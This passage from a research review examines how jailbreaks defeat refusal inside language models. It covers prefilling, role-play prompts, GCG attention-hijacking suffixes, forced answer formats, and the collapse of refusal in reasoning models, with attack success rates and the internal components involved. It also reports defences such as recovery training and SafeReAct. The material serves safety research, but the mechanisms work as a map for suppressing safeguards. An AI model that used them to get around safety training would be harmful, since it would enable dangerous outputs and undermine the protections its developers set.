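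The harm reading still has some influence on refusal. With a weaker, noncommittal prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words did not predict refusal.

Next, Kwon added the harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations while the model continued a prefilled answer. The experiment covered the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens.

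| Where Kwon added the direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the answer only | 9% |

The effect is confined to the early part of the answer but spans more than one token. Much of it depends on the prefilled words, since adding the direction only to the tokens the model generated restored at most 3% of refusals.

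In a related run, the harmfulness direction restored 48% of refusals and random directions of the same size restored 14%, so part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model's activations. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with one from harmful requests brought refusal back to 100%, but so did using one from harmless requests. Any sufficiently large disruption at that point seems to stop the harmful answer.

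Using activations from the model's own refusals worked better. Kwon took the average activation early in normal refusals, subtracted the average activation early in prefilled answers, and added the difference to the activations in new prefilled answers. This restored 74% of refusals on requests not used to compute the averages, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar for Phi-3-mini. The model can therefore still refuse after a compliant opening, but the opening puts it in a state that doesn't lead to refusal.

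The comparison with base models shows where this dependence comes from. Kwon blocked attention from the early generated tokens to the prefilled words. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt.

| Model | Harmful content after prefilling | Attention to the prefill removed | Equal attention removed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
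| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models have no safety training, yet their harmful answers depended just as much on attention to the prefilled opening. Prefilling therefore seems to work mainly because models ordinarily continue the text they are given. When Kwon cut the attention to the opening, the chat model moved much more of the freed probability to refusal words than the base model did, so safety training had some effect. But the refusal rate rose only from 3% to 24% in the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, and refusals did not clearly return in the 7-billion-parameter one.

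Kwon worked alone and ran the full set of interventions on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The study also identified refusals by matching stock phrases, but this was rarely a problem for ordinary prefilling. Of 48 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B that the method had counted as non-refusals, a closer reading found that 45 were harmful. The agreement between base and chat models is the most informative result and the one that most needs to be replicated in larger models.

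### Training a model to return to refusal

If a model continues harmful answers because it was never trained to stop, examples of stopping should help. Qi and colleagues created 256 such examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. This text is incoherent, so ordinary training data contain nothing like it.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise −log π(r | x, h_≤k), where x is the request, r is the refusal and h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time they left out the harmful tokens, and otherwise they chose k at random from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in harmless requests with its original answers. The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded before and after this additional training.

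| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming barely changed. The improvement against prefilling is the least surprising, since the attack closely resembles the training examples. The results for sampling and suffixes are a better test of the theory, because neither attack places harmful words in the answer directly. Suffixes still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, so either they do more than change the opening or the model had not fully learned to recover.

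The training also made the model's later predictions diverge further from the base model's, as the theory requires. It did little to protect the model against fine-tuning on harmful examples, although the model lost slightly less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless ones.

### Harm that begins later in the answer

A model can be redirected to a harmful answer even when it is well into a refusal, though shallow alignment might suggest otherwise. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run to a random point, inserted the beginning of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Success rates were above 75% in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. In some cases the refusal had already gone on for many tokens, and even ten harmful tokens could redirect it.

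They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways. They trained one version on ordinary refusals and another on a variant of Qi and colleagues' recovery examples in which every harmful opening was 50 tokens long. For the third, they inserted harmful text into refusals and trained the model to go back to refusing. In each example, they inserted the text at whichever of 32 positions made the model most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives attack success rates for harmful text of two lengths.

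| Further training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Prefilled, 25 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training models to recover from harmful openings only partly helped them recover from harmful text inserted in the middle of an answer. It also helped less when the prefill was longer than those used in training. Training on insertions largely fixed the failures on insertions, but it did no better against prefilling, and did worse in Gemma-2-9B. Each version seems to have learned to recover mostly from situations like those in its training.

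In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) find that inserting a few tokens at any step can substantially change how safely a model continues. They treat shallow alignment as a special case of this weakness. They also report that how closely a model's hidden states align with refusal directions does not predict how well the model resists insertions. A strong internal refusal signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing after someone inserts tokens into its answer.

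These findings are compatible with what Qi and colleagues measured. If safety training barely changes the later predictions, a model should be vulnerable wherever harmful text appears later in the answer. The findings contradict the idea that a safe opening protects the rest of the answer. The practical danger is narrower than the success rates suggest, because inserting text, like prefilling, requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives.

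Models can also recover late in an answer without retraining. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from the tokens that mark the start of its turn. These are among the post-instruction tokens, where activations in earlier experiments clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Inserting the start-of-turn tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model start refusing.

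## What jailbreak prompts do inside the model

Prefilling supplies the first words of a harmful answer, but someone with only a chat window has to get the model to produce those words itself. A jailbreak prompt must therefore change what the model computes before it answers. The prompt could weaken the model's recognition of harm, keep that recognition from causing a refusal, draw attention away from the request, or strengthen a competing tendency, such as continuing a text or keeping to a format.

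### Lowering the harm signal

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, most of them from *Jailbroken*. They used Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, MPT-7B-Chat, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. To measure how strongly the models recognized harm, they took the difference between the mean activations for harmful requests and for harmless rewrites of them. They calculated how similar each prompt's activations were to this direction.

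In Vicuna-13B, the similarity rose steeply towards the end of a plain harmful request. When a jailbreak succeeded, the similarity at that point was much lower. Most of the models showed this drop, though it was small in MPT-7B.

The harm signal fell most for two types of prompt that mix the harmful request with unrelated writing tasks, but neither was among the most successful attacks. One of them succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 30% to Qwen-14B. A role-play prompt lowered Qwen's harm signal less but succeeded on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model.

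This comparison is weaker than it seems because the average drops include only successful attempts. For an attack that works a third of the time, the average leaves out the two thirds that failed, so it can't show whether they failed because the signal stayed high. The unrelated tasks may also lower the reading simply by filling the prompt with harmless text.

It is also unclear whether the direction measures harm. Ball and colleagues computed it at the tag that ends the user's turn. Activations at tokens after the request tend to cluster by whether the model is about to refuse, so the drop may be a drop in refusal. When they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole request, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT-7B.

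The same doubt applies to *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, which trained probes on the last token of harmful and harmless prompts in five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, the probes labelled three of seven kinds of jailbreak as safe at every layer, but labelled prompts from some of the others as harmful by the final layers. *JailbreakScope* also translated the probes' directions into words, and two of the three kinds of probe gave "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. These probes may have been detecting whether the model was about to comply or refuse, instead of whether the request was harmful.

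### Harm recognised at the request but not passed on

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal reading but leave the harm reading high. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined this pattern in role play, where the harmful request is usually still stated openly. They wrote four role-play prompts, with settings such as a military briefing or a historical case study, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

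For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammar and output format. They gave the model both requests, each with and without the role play. Subtracting the average activation for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones removes much of what the two sets share, including the role play.

Let r be this difference without role play and δ the difference with it. The measure is

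ρ = (δ · r) / |r|².

A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong along its usual direction as it was without role play, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. The researchers calculated the score at two places. Over the tokens of the request, it measures how much harm recognition the model retains. Over the template tokens that introduce the answer, it measures how much of that recognition reaches the point where refusal begins. For example, suppose r = (4, 0) at both places. If a role play leaves δ = (3, 1) at the request and (0.4, 0.5) at the start of the answer, the scores are 0.75 and 0.10.

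Without role play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With it, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four prompts. For most models the role play also replaced a short standard system prompt, but Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.

Three of the models still refused enough requests for a comparison. On one set of requests, when role play stopped the model from refusing, the late-layer score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 where the answer begins. When the model kept refusing, the score where the answer begins was 0.26–0.30. A second set of requests gave similar results. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation".

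Role play therefore removes most of the signal at the start of the answer even when the model still refuses, and somewhat more when it doesn't. Some of the groups of requests that were still refused were very small, with Llama refusing only four of 457 under one role play. The low score could also result from the model already being set to answer. If it is about to write the same kind of report for both requests, its activations at that point will be similar whatever led it to answer.

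Interventions give better evidence. Adding the missing activation difference back at the start of the answer restored refusal, in some settings on every request. This shows that activations at that point can control refusal, although the test used the same requests as the calculation of the difference.

Next, the researchers divided each role play into a persona, a scenario, and a final part containing the task and its rules. They tried every combination on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

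| Parts of the role play included | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Task and rules | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona, task and rules | 50.9% |
| Scenario, task and rules | 65.8% |
| All | 80.2% |

The three parts add about 4, 5 and 13 percentage points separately but 66 together, so testing one part alone would have missed most of its effect.

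In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one middle layer. When they ran a prompt with the scenario but replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without it, harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not reproduce this drop. The reverse swap raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the three heads do more to sustain the jailbreak than to create it. Of the 258 test requests, 230 had appeared in earlier analyses that may have guided the search for these heads.

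No one yet knows what the three heads compute. The team suspected that they distinguish requests to carry out an activity from requests to analyse it. When the team inserted the heads' outputs from a prompt to carry out an activity into a prompt to analyse it, the rate of harmful answers fell by 44 to 59 points. But swapping outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate, so the heads may be responding to wording.

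The interventions also affected benign requests. One intervention shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average without the scenario. When there was no persona, this reduced harmful answers in all four models but raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Under the military role play, Gemma's refusal of benign requests rose from 1.6% to essentially all of them. Yet the share of its answers that contained useful help rose from 9% to more than 43%. Most of the original answers had been repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and many of the refusals offered safe advice.

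### Drawing attention away from the request

Attention heads carry information from the request to the post-instruction tokens. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a string that attracts more attention leaves less for everything else. Suppose a head would add 5 to the refusal direction if all its attention were on the request, and that attention to other text adds nothing. With 80% of its attention on the request, the head adds 4. If a suffix reduces that share to 10%, the head adds only 0.5, even though the request is the same.

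Arditi and colleagues found this kind of shift in Qwen-1.8B-Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, activations on the harmful requests were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, and the random string made little difference. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment almost to the level of harmless requests. It also shifted the attention of the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction from the request to the suffix, and these heads then contributed less.

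They studied only one suffix on one small model, and they note that their result contrasts with an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. Both results can hold if recognising harm and refusing are separate, because a suffix could then suppress refusal without affecting recognition.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied suffixes on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B with GCG, a widely used suffix-generating program, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. GCG designed each suffix for a single request, but most also worked on others, and the strongest succeeded on 20–60% of all the requests.

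To find out how the suffixes work, the team blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows it. When they blocked the path to the template tokens just before the answer, nearly every jailbreak that had worked now failed. Blocking the other paths only occasionally had this effect. The team also copied the attention outputs at those template tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one with the same request. In most of 300 such pairs, the failed jailbreak then succeeded.

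A suffix might achieve this just by making the model open its answer agreeably. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with an agreeable opening prefilled. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffixes did more than produce an agreeable opening. This may help explain why adversarial suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests after Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings.

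The team measured how strongly a suffix dominates the last template token with the score

D = (a · A) / |A|²,

where A is everything that attention adds to that token in a given layer and a is the part that comes from the suffix. The scores of all the contributing tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than one and a half times as high as the other kinds of text the team appended, including a hand-written instruction to cooperate that also works as a jailbreak. The request's own score was very low when a GCG suffix succeeded.

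Across 350 suffixes, those that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The correlation persisted when the researchers looked only at attempts the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. To test causation, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma-2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points.

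This is good evidence that optimised suffixes work by diverting attention. It is weaker evidence that hand-written prompts work the same way, because the hand-written instruction dominated the template tokens much less.

### Competition from continuing text, formats and personas

A jailbreak can also leave the refusal mechanism in place and strengthen something that competes with it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a phrase that begins a step-by-step answer and placed it either inside the user's message or immediately after it, which amounts to prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat never complied when the phrase was inside the message, but when it came after, attack success was 16%, 26% and 58% on three sets of harmful requests.

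The researchers looked for attention heads that accounted for the difference and switched them off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised attack success, and a continuation head if switching it off lowered attack success. The table shows the results of changing three heads together on two of the sets.

| Change to Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
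|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% |
| Safety heads off | 34% | 75% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4% | 16% |
| Continuation heads off | 11% | 44% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64% | 92% |
| Random heads off | 16% | 58% |

Amplifying the continuation heads had a large effect, but switching them off prevented only a minority of the successful jailbreaks. Switching a head off better indicates what it normally contributes, because amplification shows what it can do when pushed beyond its normal range. Most of the tendency to continue must therefore come from elsewhere. This fits Kwon's finding that base models also depend heavily on the opening of an answer.

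The safety heads had different functions in the two models that Deng and colleagues studied. In their version of the reply-inversion test, the model must say "Yes" if a request is harmful. Switching off Llama's safety heads reduced correct detection of harmful requests from 89% to 52%, so these heads seem to help recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching them off changed nothing, but amplifying them made the model answer "No" to many harmful requests, as adding a refusal direction does.

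Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) saw a similar competition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of unpublished size. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how features inside the model influence each other and its output. In one attack, the prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle, and the model began to give instructions before it had recognised what the request was about. Features that favour grammatical, coherent text then kept the answer going, and Claude refused only after finishing the sentence. Although it covers only one attack, this analysis suggests that the end of a sentence can give the model a new chance to refuse.

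Strict answer formats also compete with refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused some of the questions when asked without answer options, but almost never when they had to choose a letter. They were about as likely to choose correctly on questions they would otherwise refuse as on those they would answer, so refusing a question did not mean that the model lacked the answer.

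On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding an instruction to reply with a single letter reduced the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. A sentence that only described the question as multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The drop is unsurprising by itself, because an instruction to write one letter makes every other first word less likely. The activations in Llama's 11th layer are more informative. Their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11–0.12 for the open questions and about 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. The difference was weak in Qwen.

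Epifantsev and colleagues explain this as a race where the model settles on a letter before refusal has time to build up, but their own measurements make that doubtful. Llama settles on a letter between layers 15 and 18, but the refusal signal is already low in layer 11, and a later layer can't affect an earlier one while the model is reading the prompt. The format instruction must therefore weaken refusal before the model chooses a letter.

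Competition may still contribute later. When the researchers switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. If the other words had shared the lost probability in proportion, refusal would have reached only about 0.012. But 0.05 is far below the refusal probability for open questions, and in Qwen refusal did not return.

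Personas may also compete with refusal, because refusing is part of the character a chat model normally plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant persona. Steering the models away from that persona made them more likely to adopt other personas, and holding them near it reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks.

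But a jailbreak doesn't require a change of persona. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction and saw no other change in the models' personality. A change of persona may not be enough either, since the persona in Chowdhury and colleagues' role plays added only about four points to harmful answers when used alone.

### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

These attacks begin differently, but there is some evidence that they converge before the model answers. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations on requests with and without it. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the activations during successful attacks of other types. In Qwen1.5-14B, almost every vector stopped almost every attack. In the other three models, 0% to 14% of the attacks still succeeded on average, compared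 with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same size was subtracted. Even vectors from unintelligible suffixes worked against attacks in ordinary language. Adding a jailbreak vector to the activations for plain harmful requests could also cause a jailbreak, and did so much more often than adding a random vector.

The vectors also resembled each other, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. As with Joad and colleagues' refusal directions, this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because every vector starts from the same point, in this case the activations for plain harmful requests.

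This also suggests a simpler reason why the vectors transfer. Subtracting any of them moves the activations partly back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The experiment shows that the same subtraction can counter different attacks, but those attacks may still work through different mechanisms.

He and colleagues claim a more specific common pattern, in which jailbreaks suppress the attention head that contributes most to words of refusal and strengthen the one that contributes most to words of agreement. They identified these two heads in each model and report the pattern for all seven kinds of jailbreak. The table gives their results for six of the attacks on Llama-2-7B (the paper gives conflicting figures for the seventh). A value of 1 means the refusal head is as active as it normally is on harmful requests, or the agreement head is as active as it normally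 is on harmless ones.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (refined by other language models) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rule-based) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (rule-based) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN (evolved by repeated variation) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved by repeated variation) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

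The figures don't support "all", because GCG and PAIR left the refusal head fully active, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly affected the agreement head. Each attack did shift the balance between the two heads, but a jailbreak must do this almost by definition, since a model that answers has to favour words of agreement over words of refusal. The differences between rows are more interesting because they suggest that some attacks mainly add agreement and others mainly remove refusal. However, the method counts only a head's direct effect on the output words, so it would miss earlier heads that cause these changes.

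In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 kinds of attack and emphasised the differences between attacks. According to He and colleagues' summary, simple linear directions capture a shift that jailbreaks share, but different attacks also produce distinct activation patterns. A defence built around the shared shift could miss part of what makes a particular attack work.

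Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, go further and explain each successful prompt separately. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers. It then looks for the smallest set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that restores the refusal. Each change applies to one token and one sparse-autoencoder feature, and replaces the jailbreak's value along that feature's direction with the value from the plain request.

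Testing every possible change would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each as

(g · v) [(h₀ − h) · v].

Here v is the feature's direction, h is the token's activation in the jailbreak, and h₀ is the matching activation in the plain request. The gradient g measures how changes in h affect the KL divergence between the two prompts' predictions for the first word of the answer. The method repeatedly makes the change that should reduce the divergence most, recalculating the estimates each time because one change can alter the effect of the next.

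In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about six changes restored the refusal. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, and only in its later layers. Two earlier methods, including one adapted from Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most of the changes were to tokens of the request. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards punctuation and the post-instruction tokens, where the studies of role play and suffixes also found the decisive activations.

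In one case, a prompt that assigned Llama a privileged technical mode got it to help someone acquire illegal firearms. Llama refused after two changes in a middle layer, which strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble a programming task. An explanation from an earlier layer was harder to interpret. It took five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely.

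LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the answer's first word matches that of a refusal, which doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is safe. Changes that restore refusal also don't necessarily reverse what made the jailbreak work. Kwon found that large disruptions could stop a harmful answer even when they were unrelated to harm. LOCA's changes are much smaller and more targeted, but changing other sets of features might restore refusal on the same prompt just as well.

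## Refusal in models that reason before answering

Most of the models discussed so far begin their answer with the first word they write. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought about the request, then an answer that depends on both the request and the reasoning. A decision to refuse could form before the reasoning starts, during it, or between the reasoning and the answer.

If x is the request and c is a chain of thought, the probability of a refusal is

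P(refusal | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(refusal | x, c).

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that reasoning, and the second is the probability that it then refuses. A jailbreak can change either one. The model's activations affect both factors, but because the reasoning is also text, researchers can copy it from one run into another to test its effect separately.

### How early the outcome forms

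Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, and five answers for each chain. Three of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output (distillation). OpenAI had trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, to reason about its safety policy. In all four, the answers to a request varied much less when they followed the same chain than when they followed different ones, so the reasoning affects whether a model refuses.

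The team then selected requests for which nearly all the variation in outcome came from the reasoning. In the distilled Llama, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one crime, the model refused in all 15 runs when that sentence described someone asking how to commit it, but complied when the sentence presented the crime as something to figure out. The same openings had similar effects in the distilled Qwen, which had been trained to imitate the same teacher. This resembles shallow safety alignment, except that the decisive words come at the start of the reasoning rather than the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

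For most requests, whether the model will refuse is fairly predictable from the first token of its reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the activations at that token in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes gave a random refused request a higher refusal score than a random answered one 84% to 95% of the time. This doesn't prove that the outcome is already fixed at that point, since the probes may only be detecting how harmful the request looks. But switching the reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

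The written deliberation also had less influence than it appeared to. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically detectable effect on the answer.

### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the activations from that of the reasoning text. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, all of which it normally refused. They computed one refusal direction at the end of the request and another at the end of the reasoning. They then steered the model away from refusal while controlling which reasoning was in its context.

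| Direction used for steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From the end of the request | Original | 39% |
| From the end of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| From the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| From the end of the request | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

Steering overturned fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was left in place and many more when it was removed, so the reasoning seems to have been supporting the refusals. The last row shows the reverse test, in which the model ran unsteered but was given reasoning written under steering. It answered 48% of the requests, but the unsteered activations were still enough to make it refuse the rest.

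Steering and rewritten reasoning together produced 94% compliance, whereas they would have produced about 68% (1 − 0.61 × 0.52) if they worked independently. This would make sense if the activations and the text both contribute to one total, and removing either contribution often leaves enough for a refusal.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret because none of the conditions removes the reasoning without also steering the model. Some requests might have succeeded without the steering. The safety classifier that judged the answers agreed with human labels on only 43 of 50 examples, so the gap between 39% and 43% is weak evidence of a real difference.

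The choice of requests matters more, because the model had refused all 100 after reasoning about them. Unsurprisingly, the reasoning supported refusal. Reasoning may have the opposite effect on requests that the model answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that R1-distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters were much safer with their reasoning switched off.

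### The refusal cliff

One explanation is that models detect a harmful request while reasoning, but their internal refusal signal collapses just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers, then applied it at every token up to the end of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety, including the R1-distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, the probe's refusal score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models, then collapsed at the last few tokens, which are the template that closes the reasoning. The safer models Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no collapse. Cutting the reasoning short made the collapse smaller and refusals more common.

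The probe may not measure an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusal were all responses to harmful requests, while its examples of ordinary answers came from a general chat dataset, so a probe that detected harm would have passed the same test. The high score during reasoning may therefore mean only that the model has detected a harmful request, which need not lead to refusal.

Yin and colleagues then looked for attention heads that lower the score at the closing template. They took what each head alone adds to the residual stream, Δh, and scored it with the probe's weights w and constant b:

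s = w · Δh + b.

A few attention heads, mostly in the later layers, had strongly negative scores, and the team called them refusal suppression heads. Switching off 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is better evidence than the probe scores because it concerns what the model wrote. According to the abstract, these were 3% of the suppression heads, but the method suggests they were 3% of all the model's heads.

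The researchers also restored most refusals in two of the models with a small amount of fine-tuning, using the 700 safety examples with the largest collapse, out of about 40,000. The introduction gives this share as 1.3% and the resulting attack success as below 5%. The results table gives the share as 1.7% and shows attack success falling from 19–38% to 3–6%.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead places the failure at the start of the reasoning. The team compared R1-distilled models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. The refusal signal in the distilled models dropped at the first token they wrote, though much less in the 7-billion-parameter model. Part of this drop may simply reflect the choice of opening word, because the team derived its refusal directions from heads that influence whether an answer begins with "Sure"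 or "I", and the distilled models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse.

Making the reasoning start with a single safety-related word still cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion one. The two accounts are compatible because the signal could fall at the start, recover during the reasoning and fall again at the end. Intervening at one point can also restore refusal even when the failure arose elsewhere, as Kwon found with prefilled answers.

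### Safety mechanisms masked by reasoning training

These repairs suggest that reasoning models keep some ability to refuse. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that reasoning training masks a model's earlier safety mechanisms without erasing them. On this account, reasoning training suppresses refusal much as safety training usually suppresses harmful answers.

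The first evidence came from adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt, which lowered the rate of harmful answers from 33% to 17% in R1-distilled Llama-8B and from 45% to 23% in the distilled Qwen-7B. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 11 percentage points in both models.

Next, they removed parts of the network that seemed to matter for reasoning. They scored each weight w by

|w| · ‖x‖,

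where ‖x‖ measures how strong the weight's input is across a dataset. They deleted weights that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems but outside the top 30% on safe answers. Both models became clearly safer, while deleting a random 20% made little difference. However, this procedure deliberately spares whatever matters most for safe answers. The researchers also built their set of safe answers from one of the two benchmarks they used for testing, and chose the cut-offs by the results on the other.

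Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of additional weights so that the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model. A second term in the training objective keeps the full model's activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. The training includes no written refusals for the model to imitate.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After | Mathematics before | After |
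|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 2% | – | – |
| R1-distilled 32B | 27% | 3% | – | – |

The method also cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained for medicine, and from 47% to 3% in one trained for finance, so masking may not be specific to reasoning. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased, but Li and colleagues counted these refusals by matching stock phrases. Yang, Meier and colleagues found that such matching detected only 36% of a distilled model's refusals.

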